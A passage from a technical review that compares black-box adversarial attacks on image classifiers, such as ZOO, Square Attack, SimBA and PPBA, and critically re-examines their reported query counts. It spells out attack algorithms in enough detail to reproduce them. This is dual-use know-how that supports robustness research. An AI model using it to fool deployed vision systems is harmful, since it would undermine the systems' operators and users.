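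ZOO's first successes had less distortion, so AutoZOOM may have needed fewer queries partly because it accepted larger changes. Tu and colleagues also counted the queries needed to get below a common distortion limit, and AutoZOOM still needed 99.3% fewer. But that limit was loose, since it corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 7.3, more than any of the four attacks averaged at first success. Their untargeted test is more convincing because the distortions were closer, at about 2.5 for ZOO and 2.8 for AutoZOOM. ZOO needed 271,628 queries on average and AutoZOOM needed 1,695, or 99.4% fewer.

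The autoencoder made less difference. It cut AutoZOOM's mean query count by 5% and ZOO's by 29%. ZOO also succeeded on eight more of the 50 images when it used the autoencoder, but with twice the L2 distortion. The test may slightly overstate the autoencoder's benefit, because its training photographs came from the same ten classes as the attacked images and the targets. Tu and colleagues recommend bilinear interpolation for testing a model's robustness, since it needs no training.

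On MNIST, ZOO needed 35,738 queries when c started at 0.1 but only 13,325 when c started at 10. The published savings compare every attack with ZOO at the smallest starting value. When both attacks started at 10, AutoZOOM with bilinear interpolation still saved 95% of queries on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10.

### GenAttack replaces the gradient estimate

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm instead of estimating gradients. It starts with a population of randomly perturbed copies of the image and scores each by the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' combined probability. Copies with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and a child takes each pixel value from one of its two parents. The attack then adds random changes to some of the values, clips any that exceed an L-infinity limit, and repeats.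 Each new generation also keeps the best copy from the previous one.

For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues added a smaller attack space and a rule that adjusts the rate and size of the random changes during the attack. They report 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3 and credit both additions with a significant part of the attack's efficiency. But that figure compares two complete attacks with different search methods, so it doesn't measure how much the smaller space contributed.

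The factors for small images, 2,126 on MNIST and 2,568 on CIFAR-10, need even more care. Tu and colleagues found that ZOO's first success on CIFAR-10 took between 10,000 and 26,000 queries on average, depending on the starting value of c. Dividing those counts by 2,568 would leave GenAttack with about ten queries at most, which is implausible for a method that scores a whole population in every generation. Alzantot and colleagues probably counted ZOO's entire run, including up to nine rounds of search for c. Nine rounds of 1,000 iterations use 2.3 million queries, which would leave GenAttack with about 900.

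### Changing only the attack space

AutoZOOM also tests the smaller space directly, by comparing the autoencoder version with the same attack on the full image. The smaller space saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the full-size attack never succeeded within 200,000 queries, so Tu and colleagues report a saving of "at least 95%", but they don't show how they calculated it. Comparing the reduced attack's mean of 13,525 queries with the 200,000 limit gives a saving of at least 93%, and 95% would need a baseline of about 270,000. The true saving could be larger than either figure, since nobody knows when the full-size attack would have succeeded.

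*Prior Convictions* has a larger test, on 10,000 photographs. Ilyas and colleagues based their attack on bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how good that action was. Here the action is a guess v at the direction of the gradient, which the attack keeps from one step to the next. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
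2. Move the image a small distance ε along each variant and query the model both times.
3. Shift v towards the variant that raised the classification loss more.
4. Move the image along the updated v.

With L as the classification loss, which this attack tries to raise, the third step adds a multiple of

Δ = u · [ L(x + ε(v + δu)) − L(x + ε(v − δu)) ] / (δε)

to the guess. Two queries are therefore enough to improve v, and measurements from earlier steps remain useful because successive gradients are similar. In the version with tiling, v has a single value for each six-pixel tile in each colour channel. That leaves about 7,500 variables instead of 268,203. Ilyas and colleagues list the same step sizes for both versions and allowed each untargeted attack 10,000 queries.

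| Size limit | Tiling | Failures | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | No | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| L2 | No | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| L2 | Yes | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Tiling cut the failures by more than half under the L-infinity limit and by about half under the L2 limit. With 10,000 images, differences this large can't be chance. The mean query count over successful attacks understates the benefit, because the tiled attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. The last column largely avoids this problem by using the images on which the simpler NES attack had succeeded, where tiling cut queries by 42% and 59%. It is also fair to count every failure as the full 10,000 queries. The average then falls from 2,734 to 1,526 queries per image under the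 L-infinity limit and from 4,912 to 3,120 under the L2 limit.

Guo and colleagues made a similarly clean comparison with NES. They drew its random directions from a low-frequency subspace instead of the full image and changed nothing else. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, run on 1,000 images with a limit of 100,000 queries each, the median fell from 22,389 queries to 12,444 and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 98.6%. The mean L2 distortion was almost unchanged (6.85 before and 6.92 after). The subspace kept half the frequencies in each direction, or a quarter of the variables, so it was much larger than the one in which their white-box attack had worked so well. They report that the exact fraction of frequencies kept made little difference.

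They also say low-frequency NES has nearly four times less distortion than AutoZOOM, which seems to be a mistake. They give AutoZOOM's L2 distortion as 26.74, which is the published per-pixel value, 0.000136, multiplied by the number of values in a 256 × 256 colour image. But Inception-v3 takes larger images, and the per-pixel value appears to be a squared distortion. Correcting the image size and taking the square root gives AutoZOOM a distortion of about 6.0, slightly lower than that of low-frequency NES.

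When Guo and colleagues restricted the boundary attack to low-frequency changes, they also changed other parts of it. This decision-based attack starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies. At each step it adds a random change, moves closer to the original photograph, and keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. With low-frequency changes, the median number of queries for an acceptably small distortion fell from 4,020 to 1,128, a factor of about 3.6. But the new version also fixed the size of the random change, which by itself halved the queries per step. Without that, the saving would be closer to a factor of 1.8. The new version also chose its frequency range separately for each image, by running several ranges in parallel and repeatedly stopping the worst half, while the original had no such tuning.

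### SimBA and the cost of coordinate-wise search

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a simpler attack whose search directions can be changed without changing anything else. SimBA doesn't estimate slopes. It picks a direction at random from a perpendicular set, adds a fixed amount of it to the image, and keeps the change if the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and it discards the direction if that doesn't help either. It never uses a direction twice, so after T changes of size ε the L2 distortion is at most ε√T. Each change takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

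The directions can be single pixel values or low-frequency cosine waves. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using cosine waves instead of pixel values reduced the median number of queries from 944 to 582 for untargeted attacks and from 7,038 to 4,854 for targeted ones. On a sample image, 98% of the cosine waves lowered the model's confidence when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single pixel values, so the pixel version wasted more queries on changes it then discarded.

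The cosine version was faster on most images, but it failed on about 2.5% of the images in the targeted attack after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that some images have no suitable low-frequency perturbation, and suggest that choosing the frequency range for each image might give both speed and reliability.

SimBA's results also affect how to interpret AutoZOOM's advantage over ZOO. The pixel version of SimBA updates one value at a time, as ZOO can, yet it needs a median of only 944 queries for an untargeted attack. Coordinate-wise search therefore doesn't in itself require a large number of queries. SimBA changes a value by 0.2 as soon as it finds that this helps, whereas ZOO spends two queries estimating a slope by changing the value by 0.0001, and then moves it by about 0.002. For an attacker who wants a quick success, ZOO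 is inefficient because it measures so carefully before taking such a small step. SimBA is faster but adds more distortion. Its median of 944 queries corresponds to about 650 changes and an L2 distortion of up to 5.1.

### Why the savings are smaller than the reduction

In nearly all these tests, the number of variables fell by much more than the number of queries:

| Attack and test | Reduction in variables | Square root of that reduction | Reduction in queries |
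|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM, MNIST | 4 times | 2 | 1.5–1.7 times |
| AutoZOOM, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 4 | 1.5–1.7 times |
| AutoZOOM, ImageNet | 87 times | 9.3 | More than 14 times |
| Bandits with tiling, L-infinity | 36 times | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Bandits with tiling, L2 | 36 times | 6 | 2.4 times |
| NES, low frequencies | 4 times | 2 | 1.8 times |
| SimBA, untargeted | At least 8 times | At least 2.8 | 1.6 times |
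| SimBA, targeted | At least 8 times | At least 2.8 | 1.4 times |

The bandit figures are for the images on which NES succeeded. The theory of smaller spaces predicts a gain of s · p/m, where s is the share of the gradient's squared length inside the space. This assumes that every step has the best length for its direction. Many practical attacks use steps of a fixed length, which lower the loss in proportion to the cosine between the step and the downhill direction, rather than the cosine squared. The predicted gain is then closer to √(s · p/m). Since s can't exceed 1, the gain should be at most √(p/m), the square root of the reduction in variables.

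Every result but one stays below that square root, and low-frequency NES comes close to it. The exception is AutoZOOM on ImageNet, where the attack on the full image never succeeded. Searching a full-size image with random directions can work. In Guo and colleagues' test, ordinary NES reached the target class on 94.7% of images within 100,000 queries. The networks and size limits differed, but AutoZOOM's failure was probably due in part to its settings. Tu and colleagues kept the settings from their main experiments and don't report adjusting the step size for a space with 87 times as many variables. The other tests suggest that an attacker who shrinks the space of a well-tuned attack can expect to save between a third and two thirds of the queries.

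The evidence still clearly supports smaller attack spaces. They saved queries in score-based attacks with four search methods, for both targeted and untargeted goals, and usually led to more successful attacks. SimBA's failures in targeted attacks are the main reason for caution.

### Stages and importance sampling after 2017

AutoZOOM's results seem to weaken the case for enlarging the space. Its targeted attacks succeeded on all 50 photographs in a fixed space of 3,072 variables, the size of ZOO's first stage. ZOO failed on a quarter of the same images in a space of the same size, so those failures came from an inefficient search rather than a lack of successful perturbations. The same may be true of the bagel. A larger space might still help an attacker reduce the distortion after the first success, but the AutoZOOM experiments did not test that.

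SimBA's cosine version enlarges its attack space in stages, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding another 1/32 each time it has tried them all. Even so, 2.5% of its targeted attacks failed. Guo and colleagues did not compare this staged expansion with a fixed space, so its benefit is unknown.

The low-frequency boundary attack suggests the opposite order, from fine to coarse. When Guo and colleagues fixed the frequency range for a whole run, the larger ranges reduced the distortion quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled. The smaller ranges were slower at first but eventually reached a low distortion. Starting coarse is therefore not a safe general rule, although the result doesn't directly contradict ZOO, because this attack starts far from the photograph and works back towards it, whereas ZOO starts at the photograph.

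None of the other experiments here tests importance sampling. AutoZOOM, the bandit attack and low-frequency NES change all their variables at once, so they don't choose between coordinates. SimBA chooses its directions one at a time, but Guo and colleagues drew them with equal probability for simplicity. The evidence for ZOO's rule is therefore still a 12.5% saving in one pair of runs on one image. A better test would need no new code, because IBM's version of ZOO has an option to sample evenly. But at about 260 minutes per run on 2017 hardware, comparing the two sampling methods on 50 images would take one graphics processor 18 days.

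## Comparisons under a fixed query budget

Researchers compare whole attacks by giving each one the same images, perturbation limit and query budget. Many studies copy the conditions that Ilyas and colleagues used for their bandit attack: untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, at most 10,000 queries per image, and no change larger than 0.05 to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The most efficient attacks under these conditions work from coarse to fine, as ZOO does. They make a large change, query the model, and keep the change if the loss improves, whereas ZOO estimates slopes.

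### Flipping blocks between two values

Moon, An and Song (2019) point out in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that if the loss were linear, the strongest perturbation within an L-infinity limit ε would move every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the slope. Real networks come close to this. When Moon and colleagues ran the white-box method PGD on CIFAR-10 until it converged, most values ended at one limit or the other, and ImageNet gave similar results. An attacker can therefore consider only +ε and −ε for each value.

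Choosing separately for every value would leave far too many combinations, so the attack chooses for whole blocks. It works on a perturbation of 256 × 256 pixels in three colour channels, which it stretches to 299 × 299 for each query, and cuts each channel into blocks 32 pixels wide. That makes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks, all of which start at −ε. The attack then looks for blocks that raise the classification loss when it flips them:

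1. Take 64 blocks, flip each one on its own to +ε, and record how much the loss rises.
2. Pick the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again, because other flips may have changed its effect.
3. Keep the flip if the new gain is positive and still the largest. If another block now has a larger recorded gain, return this one to the queue with its new value.
4. Stop when the largest gain is no longer positive, then test in the same way whether any block at +ε should go back to −ε.

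After going through all 192 blocks, the attack splits each one into four that keep its sign and searches again over the resulting 768. Later rounds use 3,072, 12,288 and 49,152 blocks, the same numbers of variables as ZOO's three attack spaces, so ZOO starts at the resolution that the parsimonious attack reaches only in its third round.

This kind of search is called lazy greedy because it re-measures only the block at the head of the queue. An ordinary greedy search re-measures every remaining block after each flip, which can take up to 2,080 queries for a batch of 64. The shortcut is safe if each block's gain can only shrink as more blocks flip, a property called submodularity. A neural network's loss doesn't always have this property. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which raising one pixel adds 0.57 to the loss, but 1.43 if the other pixel is already raised. The search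 can therefore overlook a block whose gain has grown since the last measurement. Even so, greedy searches reached about as high a loss as PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

The queue also directs the attack to the most useful parts of the image first, as importance sampling does in ZOO. It ranks those parts by measured gains, whereas ZOO infers their importance from past changes.

### Results for the parsimonious attack

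Moon and colleagues attacked 10,000 photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. In the last column, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 80.3% | 900 | 1,660 | 3,303 |
| Bandits with tiling | 94.9% | 286 | 1,030 | 1,487 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 237 | 722 | 861 |

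Trying each of the coarsest blocks once takes 192 queries, so the median attack succeeds after little more than one pass over them, and 192 variables are enough for a typical photograph. The attack may not even have tried every block by then, because re-measuring blocks and testing whether to flip them back also take queries.

That seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' white-box experiments, in which attacks restricted to 147 low-frequency variables failed on almost half of the images. The likely explanation is that attackers need fewer variables when they can make larger changes to the image. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an L2 distortion of up to 25.9, about five times the average in those experiments.

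In targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with a budget of 100,000 queries, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 99.9% with a median of 5,373 queries. NES succeeded on 99.7% with a median of 12,650, and Bandits on 92.3% with a median of 18,642. The parsimonious attack probably needs fewer than 2,000 queries to go through the 960 blocks of its first two rounds, so the median targeted attack seems to succeed in the third round or soon after, at about the resolution where ZOO begins. This fits the expectation that targeting a specific wrong class requires a larger attack space.

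A smaller ε also makes the search harder. At ε = 0.01, the parsimonious attack's untargeted success rate fell to 81.3% and its median number of queries rose to 1,249. PGD still succeeded on 99.5% of the images, so nearly all of the failures came from the search. The parsimonious attack's lead over Bandits in success rate grew from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but its advantage in queries shrank. On the images where NES also succeeded, it needed 38% fewer queries than Bandits at the larger ε and 19% fewer at the smaller one.

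Moon and colleagues also started the search with blocks 64 and 128 pixels wide, as few as 12 blocks in total, and the success rate stayed high. They present this as an advantage over Bandits, whose results varied more with its settings. The comparison favours their attack, though, because they varied one of its settings, by a factor of four, but three of Bandits' settings, two of them by a factor of 100. They also never ran the search on a single fixed grid, so they didn't measure the benefit of splitting the blocks. The benefit of ZOO's stages is also unmeasured.

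### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaces the grid and the queue with random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. The attack picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε at random, and queries the model. If the loss falls, it keeps the square. Otherwise it restores the previous perturbation. The loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the attack has succeeded once the loss is below zero.

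The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On Inception-v3, the first ones are 67 pixels wide and cover 5% of the image. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and then four more times, until they are 4 pixels wide for the last 2,000 of 10,000 queries. Because a square can land anywhere, later squares can correct any part of the perturbation, which SimBA can't do because it uses each direction only once.

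Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images at ε = 0.05, with the usual budget of 10,000 queries. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter attack also restricts each value to ±ε and works from coarse to fine. Each cell gives the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
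| Bandits | 957 / 218 | 727 / 136 | 394 / 36 |
| Parsimonious | 722 / 237 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 | 129 / 39 | 95 / 43 |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 | 73 / 11 | 31 / 1 |

SignHunter, the previous best attack under an L-infinity limit, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average as Square Attack. Chance can't explain this difference, because in ten repetitions on ResNet-50 the mean varied by only about two queries. Square Attack also failed least often, on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for the other two networks. Its median attack on Inception-v3 ended after 24 queries, when the squares were still 47 pixels wide.

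Andriushchenko and colleagues tested what makes the squares effective with an ablation on ResNet-50. They kept the number of changed pixels the same but either scattered them across the image or drew a separate sign for every value.

| Changed pixels | Signs | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each value | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | 339 | 53 |
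| In a square | Separate for each value | 153 | 15 |
| In a square | One per colour channel | 73 | 11 |

Giving neighbouring pixels the same sign reduces the number of queries by 52%, compared with 15% for scattered pixels. This is some of the clearest evidence for the assumption behind ZOO's coarse grid, that neighbouring pixels tend to affect the loss in the same direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues relate this tendency to convolutional filters, which respond to small patches of the image. They show that a square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape made of the same number of pixels.

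The attack's starting pattern, however, shows that a small attack space can work without being smooth, if it contains patterns to which the network is sensitive. Before its first square, the attack covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. On ResNet-50, starting with these stripes instead of random noise reduced the median from 26 queries to 11. ZOO's coarse grid can't represent the stripes because they change abruptly from one column to the next, but they still form a small space, with 299 × 3 = 897 signs to choose on Inception-v3.

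Square Attack samples positions uniformly at random, yet it needs far fewer queries than the parsimonious attack, which ranks blocks by their gains. The two attacks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much importance sampling helps, but an attacker can evidently do very well without it.

The shrinking schedule also seems to matter fairly little. On ResNet-50, the mean stayed below 140 queries whether the first squares covered 1.25% of the image or 40%. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tried other schedules, and one that left the coarse stage sooner, by shrinking the squares faster at the start, modestly raised the mean on Inception-v3 from 218 queries to 272. Changing several squares at once also raised the mean, to 431 queries for 16 squares per step. Neither study kept the squares at one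 size throughout, which would have tested coarse-to-fine search directly.

Square Attack compares less favorably with other methods in targeted attacks. On Inception-v3 it averaged 4,584 queries, 36% fewer than the parsimonious attack's 7,184, whereas in untargeted attacks it used 73% fewer. With a limit of 60,000 queries, its L2 version failed on 33.5% of images in targeted attacks, more than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA's cosine version (25.5%).

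### Newer optimizers in the same coarse spaces

A more elaborate optimizer might find the right changes sooner. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tested one that maintains a group of 50 candidate perturbations, x₁ to x₅₀. It computes a weighted average of them,

c = Σ xₙ · exp(−α f(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−α f(xₙ))

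where f is the loss to minimize and a large α gives most of the weight to the best candidates. Each candidate then moves towards the average, with some random variation:

xₙ ← xₙ − τ(xₙ − c) + σ√τ · (xₙ − c) · ξ

Here τ is the step size, σ sets the amount of noise, and ξ is a fresh random number for each variable. The noise is proportional to the distance from the average, so the search is wide while the candidates are far apart and narrows as they come together. To save queries, the attack evaluates only 10 of the 50 candidates per step.

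Roith and colleagues ran this attack and NES on low-resolution perturbations, which the attack enlarges before adding them to the photograph. They then replaced the random variation with Square Attack's random squares. Their two low-resolution tests used 10,000 images each, and the Square Attack figures come from the 2019 study. All four attacks failed on fewer than 2% of images, so averages over successes are a reasonable guide.

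| Attack, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, low resolution | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |
| Consensus-based, low resolution | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| Consensus-based, random squares | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

The better optimizer cut queries by 70% to 81% in the low-resolution space. Random squares then cut them by a further 46% to 71%. When both could use squares, the group of candidates did slightly worse than Square Attack, which keeps a single perturbation and applies a much simpler rule. The shape of the changes therefore seems to matter at least as much as how the optimizer combines them.

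The advantage over NES mostly disappeared in targeted attacks. On Inception-v3, consensus-based optimization failed on 3.5% of images and averaged 14,478 queries, compared with 1.7% and 10,164 for NES. Its median query count was lower than that of NES on ResNet-50, but its mean was higher. Both were lower only on VGG-16. Roith and colleagues suggest that averaging is the reason. An average of perturbations within the size limit also lies within it, so the group keeps drifting inwards, whereas successful targeted perturbations may lie only at the edge. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional example but say they don't have a full explanation.

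### Occlusions and vision transformers

Roith and colleagues tested only convolutional networks in these experiments. *STROKE* extends the comparison to vision transformers, with a different kind of perturbation. The attack paints thin rectangles, or strokes, over the image in random positions, directions and colours. They are typically 24 pixels long and 2 wide. For each new stroke, the attack tries 25 candidates and keeps the one that most lowers the correct class's probability. Once the strokes cover a set share of the image, it stops adding more and tries to replace existing strokes with better ones. The attack space is small, but the search isn't coarse-to-fine because the strokes don't shrink.

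These are the untargeted results for 500 images per network, with a nominal coverage of 2% and a budget of 10,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 10,000 queries in the means.

| Network | Type | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 100.0% | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 100.0% | 180 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 99.6% | 653 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98.4% | 796 |
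| DeiT-B | Transformer | 99.8% | 592 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 98.4% | 780 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 95.2% | 1,131 |

In this test, transformers were not clearly harder to attack than convolutional networks. Two of the three transformers needed fewer queries than ResNet-50, and targeted attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time on ViT-B/16, compared with 43.0% on ResNet-50. Krone and colleagues, by contrast, found that Square Attack needed about three times as many queries on ViT-B/16 as on Inception-v3. Square Attack's design draws on how convolutional filters work, so its lead over other attacks may be smaller on transformers.

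The 2% limit is less strict than a per-image limit because it applies to the average coverage over the whole batch. When that average reaches 2%, the attack switches from adding strokes to replacing them. Images on which the attack succeeds early stop receiving strokes and keep the average low, so the difficult ones can end up with much more than 2% of their pixels covered. The attacks that the paper uses for comparison limit the area more directly.

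The results for different shapes also warrant caution. On ResNet-50, squares of 6 × 6 pixels took a mean of 1,485 queries, while circles 6.8 pixels across took 742. The two shapes cover almost the same area, so shape alone seems unlikely to explain the twofold gap, and some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

### How query counts can mislead

When query counts are averaged only over successful attacks, failing on difficult images lowers an attack's average. In the L2 comparison on Inception-v3, with distortion limited to 5, SimBA's cosine version averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 3,970 and 1,730. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all fooled, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA needed 647.

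Roith and colleagues report an even larger reversal. When they searched low-frequency cosine waves on Inception-v3, consensus-based optimization averaged 1,175 queries per success and NES averaged 3,418, but consensus-based optimization succeeded on 19.6% of images and NES on 68.7%. Over all images, consensus-based optimization averaged 8,243 queries and NES 5,443. Counting failures at the full budget is a better rule, but the result then depends on the budget. A budget of 100,000 would make each failure count as ten times as many queries.

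The size limit can matter more than the choice of attack. Square Attack's mean query count on Inception-v3 rose from 197 at ε = 0.05 to 1,013 at ε = 4/255, a limit about a third as large. Researchers usually test at 0.05, where Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successful images. Such a test is a poor measure of how well an attack finds small perturbations.

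Reported results for the same baseline also differ between studies. On Inception-v3, with the same ε and budget, the failure rate of Bandits was 4.6% in its original paper, 5.1% in Moon and colleagues, 3.4% in Andriushchenko and colleagues and 8.4% in Wang. Part of the variation comes from a bug in the original code, which selected correctly classified images without the preprocessing that the networks expect. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed it, the failure rate on VGG-16 fell from 8.4% to 2.0%. Wang's failure rates for the three networks are the original ones in reverse order, so the 8.4% for Inception-v3 may be the result of swapped columns.

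The failure rate of NES changed even more, falling from 19.7% of images in the comparison by Moon and colleagues to 1.6% when Roith and colleagues ran it on low-resolution perturbations. Roith and colleagues also changed how NES normalizes its steps, so the smaller attack space may not explain the whole improvement. But the parsimonious attack evidently outperformed NES in 2019 partly because it searched a coarse attack space while NES searched the full image.

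Using results copied from earlier papers can also exaggerate a new attack's lead. *STROKE* compares its attack with published figures for IMPACT, a 2025 attack that optimizes irregular patches. On ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, the new attack averages 796 queries, 24% fewer than the 1,044 published for IMPACT. When the same study reran IMPACT on the same images and hardware, IMPACT averaged 839 queries, so the new attack needed only 5% fewer. The new attack was still about a hundred times faster, taking 0.22 seconds per image compared with 22.53 for IMPACT.

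Rankings from untargeted attacks often don't hold for targeted ones. In tests by Moon and colleagues, Bandits did much better than NES on untargeted attacks but much worse on targeted ones. They had tuned two of Bandits' settings for the targeted attack and left the rest at their untargeted values, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Consensus-based optimization and the L2 version of Square Attack also compared less well with other methods in targeted attacks. If a method needs far fewer queries for untargeted attacks, that is therefore only weak evidence about how it will do on hard targeted attacks such as ZOO's bagel run.

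### Why ZOO's counts do not belong in the same table

ZOO minimizes the perturbation, whereas the attacks above stop as soon as they succeed within a fixed limit. A limit of ε = 0.05 allows more than 20 times the mean L2 distortion of ZOO's untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO and AutoZOOM out of their comparison because attacks that minimize distortion need many more queries.

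Published query counts for ZOO are also measured in different ways. The 384,000 queries in its first untargeted ImageNet test cover the whole run, whereas Tu and colleagues' mean of 271,628 includes only queries up to the first success. Roith and colleagues' table is meant to cover attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries, but it lists a mean of 16,800 for ZOO, copied from another study. That mean exceeds the budget, so it must come from a test with a larger one.

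Running ZOO with 10,000 queries would not be a fair test either. It would complete 39 iterations and update each of its 3,072 variables 1.6 times on average. With its step size of 0.002, a typical variable would move by about 0.003, far less than the full 0.05 that the other attacks use. A fair comparison would need a larger step size for ZOO and the same L2 limit for every attack.

AutoZOOM searches a space the same size as ZOO's smallest, but its query counts are much closer to the recent figures. Its untargeted attack took a mean of 1,695 queries at an L2 distortion of about 2.8, while the L2 version of Square Attack needed 1,100 with distortion of up to 5. Because the images and stopping rules differ, these numbers don't show which attack is more efficient, but they suggest that ZOO's coarse grid isn't the cause of its high query counts.

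## Experiments in which earlier queries or other models choose the search directions

Square Attack places its squares at random, and ZOO's coarse grid is the same for every photograph. An attacker might do better by using data to choose where to search, either from earlier queries on the same image, as in ZOO's importance sampling, or from other networks. In a controlled test on ImageNet, learning from earlier queries reduced the number of queries by 6% to 17%. Search spaces learned from other networks have produced larger gains, but mostly over attacks that search the full image. Results are mixed when they are compared with fixed low-frequency spaces.

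### Favouring changes that worked before

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) combines a low-frequency cosine space with a rule that learns from every query. The score-based attack, PPBA, has one variable for the strength of each cosine wave. It uses 1,500 variables for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception-v3, because smaller spaces made the attack fail more often and larger ones took more queries.

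At each step, PPBA changes every variable by −ρ, 0 or +ρ, with ρ = 0.01, and queries the model once. If the loss falls, it keeps the whole step, and otherwise it discards it. In both cases it updates a small table for each variable. For each of the three choices v, the table counts the steps that lowered the loss, e(v), and those that did not, i(v), with every count starting at 1. The success rate of a choice and its probability in the next step are

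r(v) = e(v) / [e(v) + i(v)]

P(v) = r(v) / [r(−ρ) + r(0) + r(+ρ)]

Suppose the counts for one variable are 3 successes and 3 failures for +ρ, 2 successes and 6 failures for 0, and 1 success and 3 failures for −ρ. The success rates are then 50%, 25% and 25%, so the attack is twice as likely to raise that variable as to lower it.

Each query tests all the variables at once, so a single result gives very little information about any one of them. Small preferences for helpful directions still improve the search because they add up across variables, while the random parts of a step mostly cancel out. If 1,500 equally important variables each had a 35% chance of moving in the helpful direction and a 32% chance of moving in the harmful one, about 92% of steps would lower a linear loss, compared with 50% if both directions were equally likely. This calculation ignores the curvature of real losses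 and the limit on the attack's size. In a test on 50 images, Li, Ji and colleagues found that more than 20% of PPBA's steps lowered the loss.

To isolate the effect of the learning rule, they ran the same attack with equal probabilities for the three choices. The test used 1,000 photographs with an L2 limit of 5 and allowed only 2,000 queries per photograph. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries, with failures counted as 2,000.

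| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits with tiling | 74.7% / 970 | 78.6% / 871 | 55.9% / 1,274 |
| SimBA, cosine waves | 87.0% / 779 | 88.5% / 722 | 61.2% / 1,181 |
| PPBA with equal probabilities | 82.9% / 790 | 88.5% / 663 | 62.1% / 1,118 |
| PPBA with learned probabilities | 84.8% / 668 | 90.3% / 548 | 65.3% / 1,051 |

The learned probabilities saved 15% of the queries on ResNet-50, 17% on VGG-16 and 6% on Inception-v3. The first two savings are too large to be due to chance, but the third is less certain. The benefit may also be larger than these figures show, because the budget was small.

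The choice of space mattered more. When Li, Ji and colleagues restricted NES to their low-frequency space, its mean query count on ResNet-50 fell by 26%, from 1,521 to 1,125, and its success rate rose from 52.0% to 79.2%. A random projection in place of the cosine waves brought no improvement over unrestricted NES (1,511 queries and 50.7%). This agrees with the theoretical result that restricting the search to a random subspace gives no advantage.

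PPBA only partly tests ZOO's importance sampling. ZOO updates some variables more often than others, whereas PPBA mainly learns which way to move each one. If the loss is roughly linear and raising a variable helps, lowering it hurts about as much, and leaving it alone falls in between. For example, success rates of 60% for raising, 50% for leaving alone and 40% for lowering give probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27%. The attack still moves the variable two thirds of the time, as it would if all three options were equally likely, so an important variable gets a better direction but no more updates. PPBA's advantage is closer to that of the bandit attack, which carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next. It doesn't show whether using more queries on some regions than on others, as ZOO does, is helpful.

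PPBA's default step is also too large when perturbations must stay small. With 1,500 variables, one step has an L2 length of about 0.32. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with L2 limits from 1 to 4. They found that PPBA's default perturbations were often too large, so they reduced ρ to 0.001.

### Predicting the scores

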